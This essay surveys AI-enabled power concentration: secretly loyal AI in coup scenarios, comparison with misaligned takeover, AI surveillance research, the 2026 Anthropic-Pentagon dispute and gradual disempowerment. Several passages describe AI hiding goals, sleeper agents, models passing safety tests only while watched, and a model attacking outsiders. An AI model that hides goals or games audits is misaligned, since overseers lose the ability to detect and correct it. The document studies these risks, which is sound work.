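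Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In another scenario, a country that fears a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the military is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will obey his illegal orders in some circumstances.

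Writing a better rule would be hard. A robot that refuses illegal orders has to decide what to do when a court and a president disagree about the law, and people may not trust a machine to make that judgement. It may also know too little about recent events to tell when someone is lying to it. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow a robot army that simply obeys the president. He thinks this would violate what the drafters of the Constitution intended, although they did not foresee robot soldiers.

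A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI, to serve one person or group. Forethought expects the main culprit to be an executive at a leading AI company. He could first replace the employees who might notice with AI systems that obey him, then order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him and train it to pass every safety test. That generation would do the same to its successors. Once the company's AI was designing or running military equipment, the executive could order a coup at any time.

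A secret loyalty goes further than an ordinary backdoor, which makes an AI misbehave when it receives some rare input. A secretly loyal AI would look for ways to serve its owner, even in situations the owner hadn't foreseen. By April 2025, researchers had built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The deception was easy to detect, and Forethought believed that nobody could yet give a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed. Tests may have become less reliable since then. AISI's researchers found that newer models often recognise when someone is testing their alignment, so an audit for hidden loyalties could miss a model that behaves well only while auditors are watching.

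Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. The cost of training already limits the field to a handful of developers. An intelligence explosion could put the leading developer far ahead of the rest. A government might also merge the companies into a single project for national security, or executives might restrict the best models to themselves on security grounds.

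Exclusive access would also make the other two developments more likely. A president could ask an unmatched AI strategist how to get loyal systems into the armed forces, and a chief executive could use unmatched AI researchers to hide a loyalty from every outside auditor.

### The parallel with misaligned takeover

In full, Davidson's comparison of the two dangers has three steps.

| Step | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup |
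|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The main difference is in step 2, and the difference in step 3 follows from it. AI that could hack, build weapons and persuade people well enough to take over for itself could do the same for an owner, so anyone who accepts MIRI's account of what a superintelligence could do has little reason to doubt that it could carry out a coup. Secret loyalty also closely resembles scheming, in which a misaligned AI acquires a hidden goal by accident and pretends to share its developers' goals, except that somebody trains a secretly loyal AI to have its hidden goal.

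Rogero would object to step 2, because he expects a superintelligence to escape any owner who has not fully solved alignment. Forethought replies that a plotter only has to believe his AI is loyal. If he is wrong, the coup might still succeed, and he would rule until the AI removed him. Misalignment would probably deter him if it were obvious, but not if the AI hid it. Rogero's argument is therefore a good reason for would-be dictators not to try, but it doesn't show that they would fail to overthrow a government.

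Davidson told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, behind misaligned takeover and ahead of terrorism with AI-designed bioweapons. Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and nearly all powerful people would support defences against such an attack. But many people want more power, and a few of them will control the strongest AI unless somebody prevents it. A ruler with loyal AI could also stay in power for a very long time, and might dominate the rest of the world if the coup happened in the country that leads in AI.

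He also considers the two dangers about equally likely, at roughly 10 percent each for the United States, though he called the figure for a coup "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to increase their influence somewhat. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as training a secret loyalty into an AI, or that the plan would work. If each of these two steps has a 40 percent chance, the combined chance is 16 percent, which he considers roughly consistent with his estimate. He wondered whether that estimate should be higher, because a president could attempt a coup as well as a company.

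These numbers are based on one researcher's intuition, and small changes to either step would change the result a lot. The argument about motives is stronger because it relies on a common human desire for power. Davidson ranks additional work on preventing coups above additional work on preventing AI takeover when he also considers how few people work on coups.

### Military, executive and corporate coups

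The three kinds of plotter would move at very different speeds.

A military coup is abrupt. Senior officers send troops to seize important buildings, declare victory and count on everyone else to go along. Such coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson notes that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so an officer planning a coup would struggle to find helpers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for helpers, and a hacked advice system could mislead the remaining soldiers.

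In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power one at a time. This usually takes years, and people may disagree about when the coup happened. Venezuela, Davidson's main example, was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In Forethought's version with AI, a president centralises AI development under a new agency and takes personal control of the results. His party wins landslides with finely targeted messages. His AI then attacks critical infrastructure. He blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

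A president who could openly make military AI loyal to himself would not need superhuman strategy to seize power. Davidson expects that such a president would use as little force as possible, so that people would keep seeing his rule as legitimate. Drones might send protesters home without shooting, and the president could fire or jail officials who refused to cooperate. He could do most of this in public and claim the legal authority to do it, so there would be no secret to expose.

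Corporate coups have few precedents. American fruit companies helped to arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has overthrown its own government. He says this is because weapons have needed soldiers to use them and because several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI company would remove the second.

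Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical company that automates its own AI research and then replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots, all of it apparently legal. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to produce an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. The company might take months or years to build its industrial base but could turn that base into an army very quickly.

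How fast such a coup seems depends on whether one counts the preparation. The drone attack would look as sudden as any takeover in MIRI's scenarios, but the plotter would first have spent a long time accumulating money and machinery. Similarly, a secret loyalty could be present in military systems for years before it was used. People who wait for an obvious attempt to seize power may find that the plotter already controls the forces that could have stopped him.

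### How far armed forces have automated

Three of the routes Forethought describes require armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons widely: a command structure that gives one person too much control, secret loyalties, and hacking. Only a secret build-up of new weapons could succeed without such adoption. When the report came out, military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for ensuring its actions were legal.

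On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the United States' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The command's approved mission is to help industry and the armed forces "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will also set up its own component of the command.

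Congress must authorise a new combatant command, which directs forces from several services. But according to the memo Vincent obtained, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation. Pressure to move quickly could therefore weaken a check on the executive, as Forethought feared.

The plan is still far from a robot army loyal to one man. An unmanned drone can have a human pilot on the ground, and the announced mission and deadlines do not settle which orders an autonomous weapon should refuse. However, Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. That safeguard matters more once one headquarters is responsible for much of a country's drone force.

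International rules are developing more slowly. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a compromise that diplomats reached in Geneva on November 21, 2026, after a week of talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. The International Committee of the Red Cross had called for binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

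The Geneva talks could affect the risk of a coup, although they are not about coups. If a treaty required a person to approve each attack, plotters would still need people willing to give that approval. Without such a treaty, armed forces could automate the decision while negotiators were still discussing the rules.

### Safeguards, rivals and distrust

Armed forces have strong reasons to prevent anyone from taking control of their weapons. They already worry about foreign spies and test what they buy. Davidson acknowledged this in the interview with AXRP, saying "the military isn't stupid". He expects a future force to consist of many kinds of equipment, run by hundreds of specialised AI systems. A company that wanted to control such a force would have to plant a loyalty in one model and make it survive in all the systems the model helped to design, while contractors and other AI systems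 checked the work. He thinks this might prove impossible.

Forethought answers that testing could come too late. If a company's internal AI is already secretly loyal, it can work extremely hard to pass the military's tests, and the company might be the only organisation expert enough to check its own products. In a war or a serious crisis, commanders might also accept badly tested weapons because falling behind an enemy seemed worse. These replies are plausible, but they depend on one company having a large lead. Military safeguards are much less help against a president who openly demands obedience, because tests showing that the robots obeyed him would only confirm that they worked as ordered.

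Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a plotter. Davidson replied that a rival's AI could give advice but could not install itself on government-owned robots or exercise an official's legal powers. So a president could succeed even if his opponents had equally good AI. Competition offers better protection against a coup by a company, because two developers of similar strength could search each other's models for secret loyalties, and the armed forces could let one company's AI run a robot while giving another's the power to shut it down.

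Filan also suggested that plotters might not trust their own AI. A company that trained a hidden loyalty into a model would know that the model can hide its goals, and should worry that it has other goals of its own. The head of an AI company presumably has a comfortable life, so even a 5 percent chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI would be a strange risk to take.

Davidson was not convinced, because an AI that can deceive people will not necessarily deceive its owner. The company could train its model to pass outsiders' tests and keep its own, more advanced tests secret from the model. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does, because a scheming model would have to work out by itself how to fool its testers, whereas a company could have a million AI researchers plan the deception and train the model to carry it out.

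Davidson conceded that fear of misalignment should make a coup less likely. To stage one, a company would have to get its AI into the armed forces quickly, before competitors supplied too much of the equipment, and an executive who feared misalignment would hesitate to do that. But Davidson expects companies to deploy their AI widely anyway, because he doubts they will be worried enough.

The July 2026 incident somewhat strengthens Filan's argument, because Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 to attack outsiders. An executive who relied on private tests would have less reason for confidence than Davidson assumed in 2025. He also could not ask many people to check the results, since each might expose the plot. Still, distrust of the AI is an unreliable defence against a coup. The Japanese officers who rebelled in 1936 probably faced a firing squad if they failed, and someone willing to risk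 his life for power may also accept a small chance that his AI will betray him.

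## The case that AI could entrench authoritarian rule step by step

Governments and companies could also escape public control over years, without a coup or anything else people would recognise as a seizure of power. Hadshar makes this case in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile with the same title as the LessWrong overview. Elections, courts and parliaments could carry on while a few people made the important decisions, as in her scenario of an America that still votes.

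### How citizens could lose their leverage

Most people have some power because others need their work. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. Anyone organising something on that scale has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that this limits how extreme a project can be, and that she expects AI to remove the limit for companies and governments as well as for people planning a coup.

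About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to the owners of AI systems. They could also do more with it than rich people can today. To get more done, a billionaire now has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to join and get them to work together, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, he could pay for more chips and run more copies. Wages might rise if a few tasks that only people can do slowed the rest of the economy, but 80,000 Hours thinks this rise could be temporary.

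Even a cynical government has a reason to look after its citizens, because healthy, educated people make productive workers who pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear, and ministers would have to keep the companies happy instead.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states, including pensions, unemployment insurance and public schools, to stave off the socialist revolutions that industrialisation threatened to cause. At the time, owners of capital and workers depended on each other. Once AI and robots can supply both production and military strength, he thinks elites will have an incentive to undo these reforms and none to support a universal basic income for the people AI has displaced. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with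 extreme consequences. He also expects no economic boom in this scenario, because people would invest less in skills that machines had made worthless.

A government without a financial reason to serve its citizens might still have to win their votes. But Hadshar argues that voters may not understand what is happening well enough to use elections to stop it. She expects events to move so fast that people will need AI to tell them what deserves their attention. Companies might train these systems to favour their own interests, or do so by accident because nobody thought carefully about the training. Elections every few years could also come too late to affect decisions made in weeks. A company with superior AI could lobby every member of Congress individually, with arguments and offers of campaign help tailored to each one.

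Hadshar worries more about the information that reaches journalists and the Supreme Court than about what reaches the general public, because these smaller groups are important checks on power. She conceded to Qureshi that people might stop using AI advisers if these became obviously untrustworthy, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes. She worries about a milder bias that never becomes bad enough to make people stop. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied part of its case and doubts that it could concentrate power by itself.

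The profile uses an invented company, Apex AI, to illustrate how the parts could combine. In 2029, Apex automates AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months, so the US government places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and he drops the idea. By 2035, the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives could openly seize control of the council but don't need to, because thousands of slightly biased recommendations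 already give them what they want.

This story involves no military force, but it is at least partly planned, since Apex's systems are quietly biased towards Apex. It also depends on the other models being too weak to detect the bias. If independent auditors had systems as good as Apex's, the president might have learned that the forecasts were slanted.

### Watching, identifying and punishing

Repression has traditionally required a lot of labour. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informers. Officers had to listen to calls and read letters themselves, so they could not follow everyone closely.

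AI reduces the labour needed at each stage of this work. Software can search recordings that officers would never have time to watch. Facial recognition can match a stranger in a crowd to an entry in an identity register, and predictive systems can pick out people who seem likely to protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes how rulers first relied mainly on brute force, later added propaganda and censorship, and can now use AI to monitor individuals and offer each one specific rewards and penalties. A regime that can quietly penalise a few organisers has less need to send troops against a mass protest, and so less need to worry about whether the troops will obey.

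Beraja and his co-authors, all economists, tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments control unrest. They took 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 by police and other public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

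The economists first found that prefectures, the local areas they compared, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Prefectures with more unrest might have bought more for another reason, such as faster economic growth, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but it is not itself an obvious reason for the police to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

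To find out whether the purchases worked, they compared how strongly the same kind of weather affected unrest in places with different amounts of AI. Their baseline result amounts to this:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

Here A is the amount of facial recognition that public security agencies had already bought, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with average purchases, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where purchases were one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was about a half rather than a quarter where the agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, so the result probably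 does not just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is modest evidence that AI can replace some of the people a repressive government depends on.

The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on political control can therefore fund better AI, which then becomes available to other governments.

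Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. Their central estimate is imprecise, with two of its four versions statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level and the others only at 10 percent. Local governments chose how much AI to buy, so some unmeasured difference between them could still explain part of the result. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors its press, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. We also cannot tell from a fall in protests whether people were frightened or the police had already detained the organisers. The data end in 2020, before police could use language models to read and summarise what people write. The study is good evidence that a narrow form of AI made local control somewhat easier, but we cannot infer from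 it how much more a government could do with current systems.

Democracies use some of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems across ten stages, from the original idea to testing, oversight and current use.

| System | Country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading licence plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding wanted people in public places |
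| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Screening welfare applications |
| Lavender | Israel | Selecting military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Predictive policing |
| Sfera | Russia | Facial recognition in public transport |

The researchers found that the same kinds of features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ significantly between the two. Police obtained data that other agencies had collected for administration. Gaps in regulation left misuse unpunished, and officials ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge. Some systems encoded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

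Sania and colleagues see a danger in surveillance systems run by many organisations, as well as in a central database. Shared systems can escape oversight because no one is clearly responsible. If a company owns the cameras, a town pays for them and several police forces search the recordings, each can blame misuse on another. Such systems could become permanent without anyone having planned national surveillance.

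The study relies on public documents about secretive systems and includes only cases that could already be classified as tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. It therefore does not show how common these features are, or whether any of the democracies became less democratic as a result. The similarities are still a reason to worry about what a later government might inherit. A leader would need to build much less to track opponents if earlier governments had already linked the databases and installed the cameras for ordinary police work.

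### Whether one state could dominate the rest

Rival countries have often ended or weakened dictatorships. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long economic and political competition. A state with a large enough lead in AI might no longer face a serious rival.

One route is economic. 80,000 Hours considers whether a country could "outgrow the world", meaning become so much richer than everyone else combined that it controls nearly all resources. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, which makes its economy a third the size of all the others combined. If it grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, this ratio rises by about 26 percent a year, and the country would produce 99 percent of world output after roughly 25 years. If it grew by only 10 percent a year, it would need about 87 years.

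Such a difference would be hard to maintain. According to 80,000 Hours, the country would need to start with more than half of world output, and no country now has more than a quarter. It would have to stop its technology from spreading and give up some of the gains from foreign trade. Its leaders would also set a dangerous example, because a faction within the country could later do the same to everyone else there. The country could instead use an early lead to claim resources in space, but a follower might build faster probes, and nobody knows whether a claim to a distant star could be defended.

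Fast imitation is the main obstacle to any monopoly on AI, but how well it protects against one depends on takeoff speed. If a follower is always six months behind and AI capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month during an intelligence explosion, they are 64 times as capable, and a delay that might have been harmless at the slower rate could be decisive. But if progress soon slowed, the follower would catch up before the leader had time to build many factories or weapons.

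Nuclear weapons make it harder for a country to turn an economic lead into military dominance. Even a country ten times as rich as its rival cannot safely invade if the rival can destroy its cities in return. To remove that threat, the richer country would have to find the rival's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, shoot down nearly everything the rival launched, or disable the systems through which the rival's commanders give orders. Advanced AI might help with all of these, but a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act before the richer country was ready.

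*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the AI company Scale AI. It argues that states would see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would sabotage it. A government could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the project and, if these failed, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war, and argues that this already roughly describes the position of the leading powers. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own AI and chip industries.

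If they are right, a race for dominance is likely to fail, because the country closest to winning becomes the target. But deterrence of this kind requires rivals to know how far a project has progressed. Satellites can detect missile tests and silos, but an intelligence explosion might consist of software improving inside buildings that look unchanged from the outside. A rival that noticed late might have to choose between striking a nuclear power's territory and accepting defeat. Nuclear weapons therefore make lasting superiority less likely but still possible, and they add a risk of war while a country pursues it.

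One state could dominate the others without putting power in a few hands. If it remained a working democracy, hundreds of millions of its citizens would still have a say, although foreigners would not. But the race for dominance could weaken that democracy. In the Apex scenario, fear of China justifies both the secret council and the merger. Carvalho similarly expects governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to win the race, then draw the companies into the security state. Such a company would have power of its own, because it could cut off a whole country's access to essential software, much as a general strike cuts off labour.

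### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Control over the AI an army depends on became a practical issue in 2026. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

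Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

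Neither side described the dispute as being over whether the military should use AI. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei stressed that he wanted AI to help defend democracies and that the department already used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that current systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. The government held that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do.

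A contract that allows every lawful use protects people only as far as the law does. In a brief supporting the company, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it. Lawmakers wrote many privacy rules when an agency could gather far more than its staff could read. If AI reads everything, the same data reveals much more about each person, without any change in the law.

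The courts have ruled differently, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She wrote that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

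The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, a supply-chain risk exists if anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to disable Claude. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. They also took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might stop working during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

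The department had cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secretive mission abroad. Anthropic gave the court press reports that linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

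On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument as a warning that American companies could be punished for refusing what the Pentagon wants. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision was still the latest on this designation when he wrote in late November.

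The dispute shows how weak a check one supplier can be. Anthropic could refuse, but the department could remove its products and look for a company with fewer objections. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other companies now have a financial reason to agree in advance. The dispute is not evidence that the US government has built a system of mass surveillance or plans to, but if an administration did want to use AI against its citizens, its suppliers might resist less than they would have a year earlier.

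There is also a good argument against letting suppliers decide. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves has a great deal of unelected power, and the majority's worry about new versions of Claude resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties. Hadshar raised this problem with Qureshi before the dispute began. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their power. Searching models for hidden loyalties could also prevent a well-meaning company from disabling its systems when a government tried to seize power with them. Neither Hegseth nor Amodei is an ideal person to decide what military AI may do, but a law passed by Congress would at least leave the decision with people voters can remove.

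Other checks did work. The two sides argued in public, judges examined the government's reasons, and one court ruled against it. A company would be unlikely to sue the defence ministry and win even part of its case in a country where AI had already entrenched authoritarian rule.

### Why power might stay distributed

Power is still fairly widely spread. No company earns 1 percent of the world's income, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. 80,000 Hours itself gives several reasons why AI might not change this.

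The most obvious obstacle to entrenchment is that many people could have access to good AI. Strong competition would keep companies selling their best models to the public instead of reserving them for insiders. If developers could also improve models by letting them work longer on each problem, rather than through ever more expensive training, more companies could afford to compete. Ordinary people might then use AI to understand policies, expose corruption and organise. Hadshar told Qureshi that the majority could even become more powerful, because AI could help large groups coordinate, which they have always found harder than small groups do.

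Wide access would weaken the argument about biased information, since people could check one company's advice against another's. It would do less to answer the argument about work. Carvalho predicts that a few companies will dominate and that elites will stop needing workers, and he notes that only the first prediction depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. Even a strike organised with excellent AI advice would achieve nothing if machines did all the work. A person with one assistant could also do far less than someone who owned the chips to run a million.

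Institutions may also adapt. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so voters, journalists, rival companies and much of the existing elite would probably oppose an attempt at it. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the best models, protecting whistleblowers, and training AI to obey the law. The welfare state is an encouraging precedent, because governments did eventually respond to the upheaval of industrialisation. But on Carvalho's account, they responded to people who could strike or revolt. Citizens are therefore more likely to obtain lasting protections while employers and armies still need them than after they have been replaced.

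The record of rich democracies also counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Turkey's recent history makes this rule look less reliable, but wealthy democracies have been very durable. Some have remained democratic despite a large income that did not come from their citizens' work. Oil revenue has helped many rulers stay in power without raising much tax, but Norway remained a democracy after finding large oil fields in 1969. It already had strong parties, courts and unions, and it later put much of the money into a public fund for the whole population.

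Norway remained a democracy after oil money made its government less dependent on its citizens' taxes. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the Norwegian state still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. An AI economy might remove all of these needs at once. Still, Norway's experience suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. An established democracy that spread the ownership of AI could have a reasonable chance of remaining one. Citizens of a state that already censors the press and forbids independent unions have far fewer ways to resist, and their police may already be buying the technology.

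## The case that people could lose control gradually without anyone seizing it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. Norway's government still depended on its citizens after it found oil, but if AI did nearly all of a country's work, its institutions might need almost nobody. Even the people formally in charge could then lose control of them. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment* and was published later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

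### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people control institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions that need people's work have a reason to look after them. They expect AI to remove this reason, as do Hadshar and Carvalho. Hadshar and Carvalho think power would pass to a small elite, but Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose it too.

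People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals or take the work back, so handing work to AI does not in itself mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of getting it back. Both losses could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous, and while parliaments and boards kept their formal authority.

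People could lose control gradually without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Suppose they gave up 3 percent of their remaining influence each year. No single year's loss would stand out, but after 50 years they would have about 22 percent of the influence they started with.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy by working, managing companies and spending their wages. If AI became cheaper and better at most jobs, each company would have a good reason to use it, because its competitors would. People would then earn less and make fewer of the decisions about what to produce. More of the economy might go towards chips and electricity for AI, and less towards things people need.

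The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs compete for followers, and until now a culture that ruined its followers tended to die out, because it needed living, working people to carry it on. If AI did the work and produced most of the news, entertainment and political argument, a movement hostile to human interests could flourish even if it ruined its followers. AI-generated content could also exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

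AI could replace a state's officials as well as its taxpayers and soldiers. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them on which ones to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards. Governments could come to see human involvement as slow, or even as a security risk.

Losing control in one area could speed up its loss in others. For example, people who lost their jobs would depend on payments from the state. The state would depend on AI companies for revenue, so it would hesitate to restrict them. If those companies' systems also produced most of what people read, voters might come to see further automation as fair and inevitable, and support laws that let AI run more of the economy, which would put more people out of work.

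In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics often examine only one of these systems and rely on another to fix it. An economist may expect the state to tax AI and share out the money. A political scientist may expect culture to restrain the state, and someone who studies culture may point to people's economic power. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable by itself. But the system each critic relies on also depends less on people than it used to, and each problem it is expected to fix puts more strain on it.

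Tom Davidson, who wrote the coup scenarios with Finnveden and Hadshar, asked why the three systems would not keep one another healthy, since they start out in fairly good condition. The systems' influence on one another could work in either direction, so the argument depends on something that pushes all three the same way. For Kulveit and his co-authors, this is the falling need for human work and thought.

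### Why aligning each AI might not be enough

Kulveit argues that people could lose control even if every AI did what its makers intended, because companies, ministries and armies will deploy many of the most important systems and align them with their own interests. An AI that serves a company will try to increase the company's profits. This benefits people only as long as the company needs them as customers or workers, or needs permission from a government that represents them.

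Kulveit gives the example of an AI that works for the US government. If it serves the government as an institution, it may end up running the state, with officials merely approving its decisions. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, that person could become a dictator. In both cases the AI does what it is supposed to do, but ordinary citizens are not in control.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* and writes that he knows of no good solution. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post proposed corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user. The commenter compared it to prosthetic legs, which let a person walk, rather than a sedan chair, which other people carry, but conceded that the idea is far from a technical plan. Another commenter pointed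 out that *Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees, possibly because it does not assume that everyone will get an AI that represents them. Even if everyone did, a loyal assistant would not give a dismissed worker any say in the company that had replaced him.

### How a slow decline could end suddenly

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one slow and one abrupt way that AI could go wrong. In both, developers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want.

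The slow failure arises because machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, an AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less in finding out whether Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expects AI to make institutions far better at pursuing measurable goals, and expects those goals to then drift away from what people care about. Police forces might reduce the number of reported crimes by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own ever more valuable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world.

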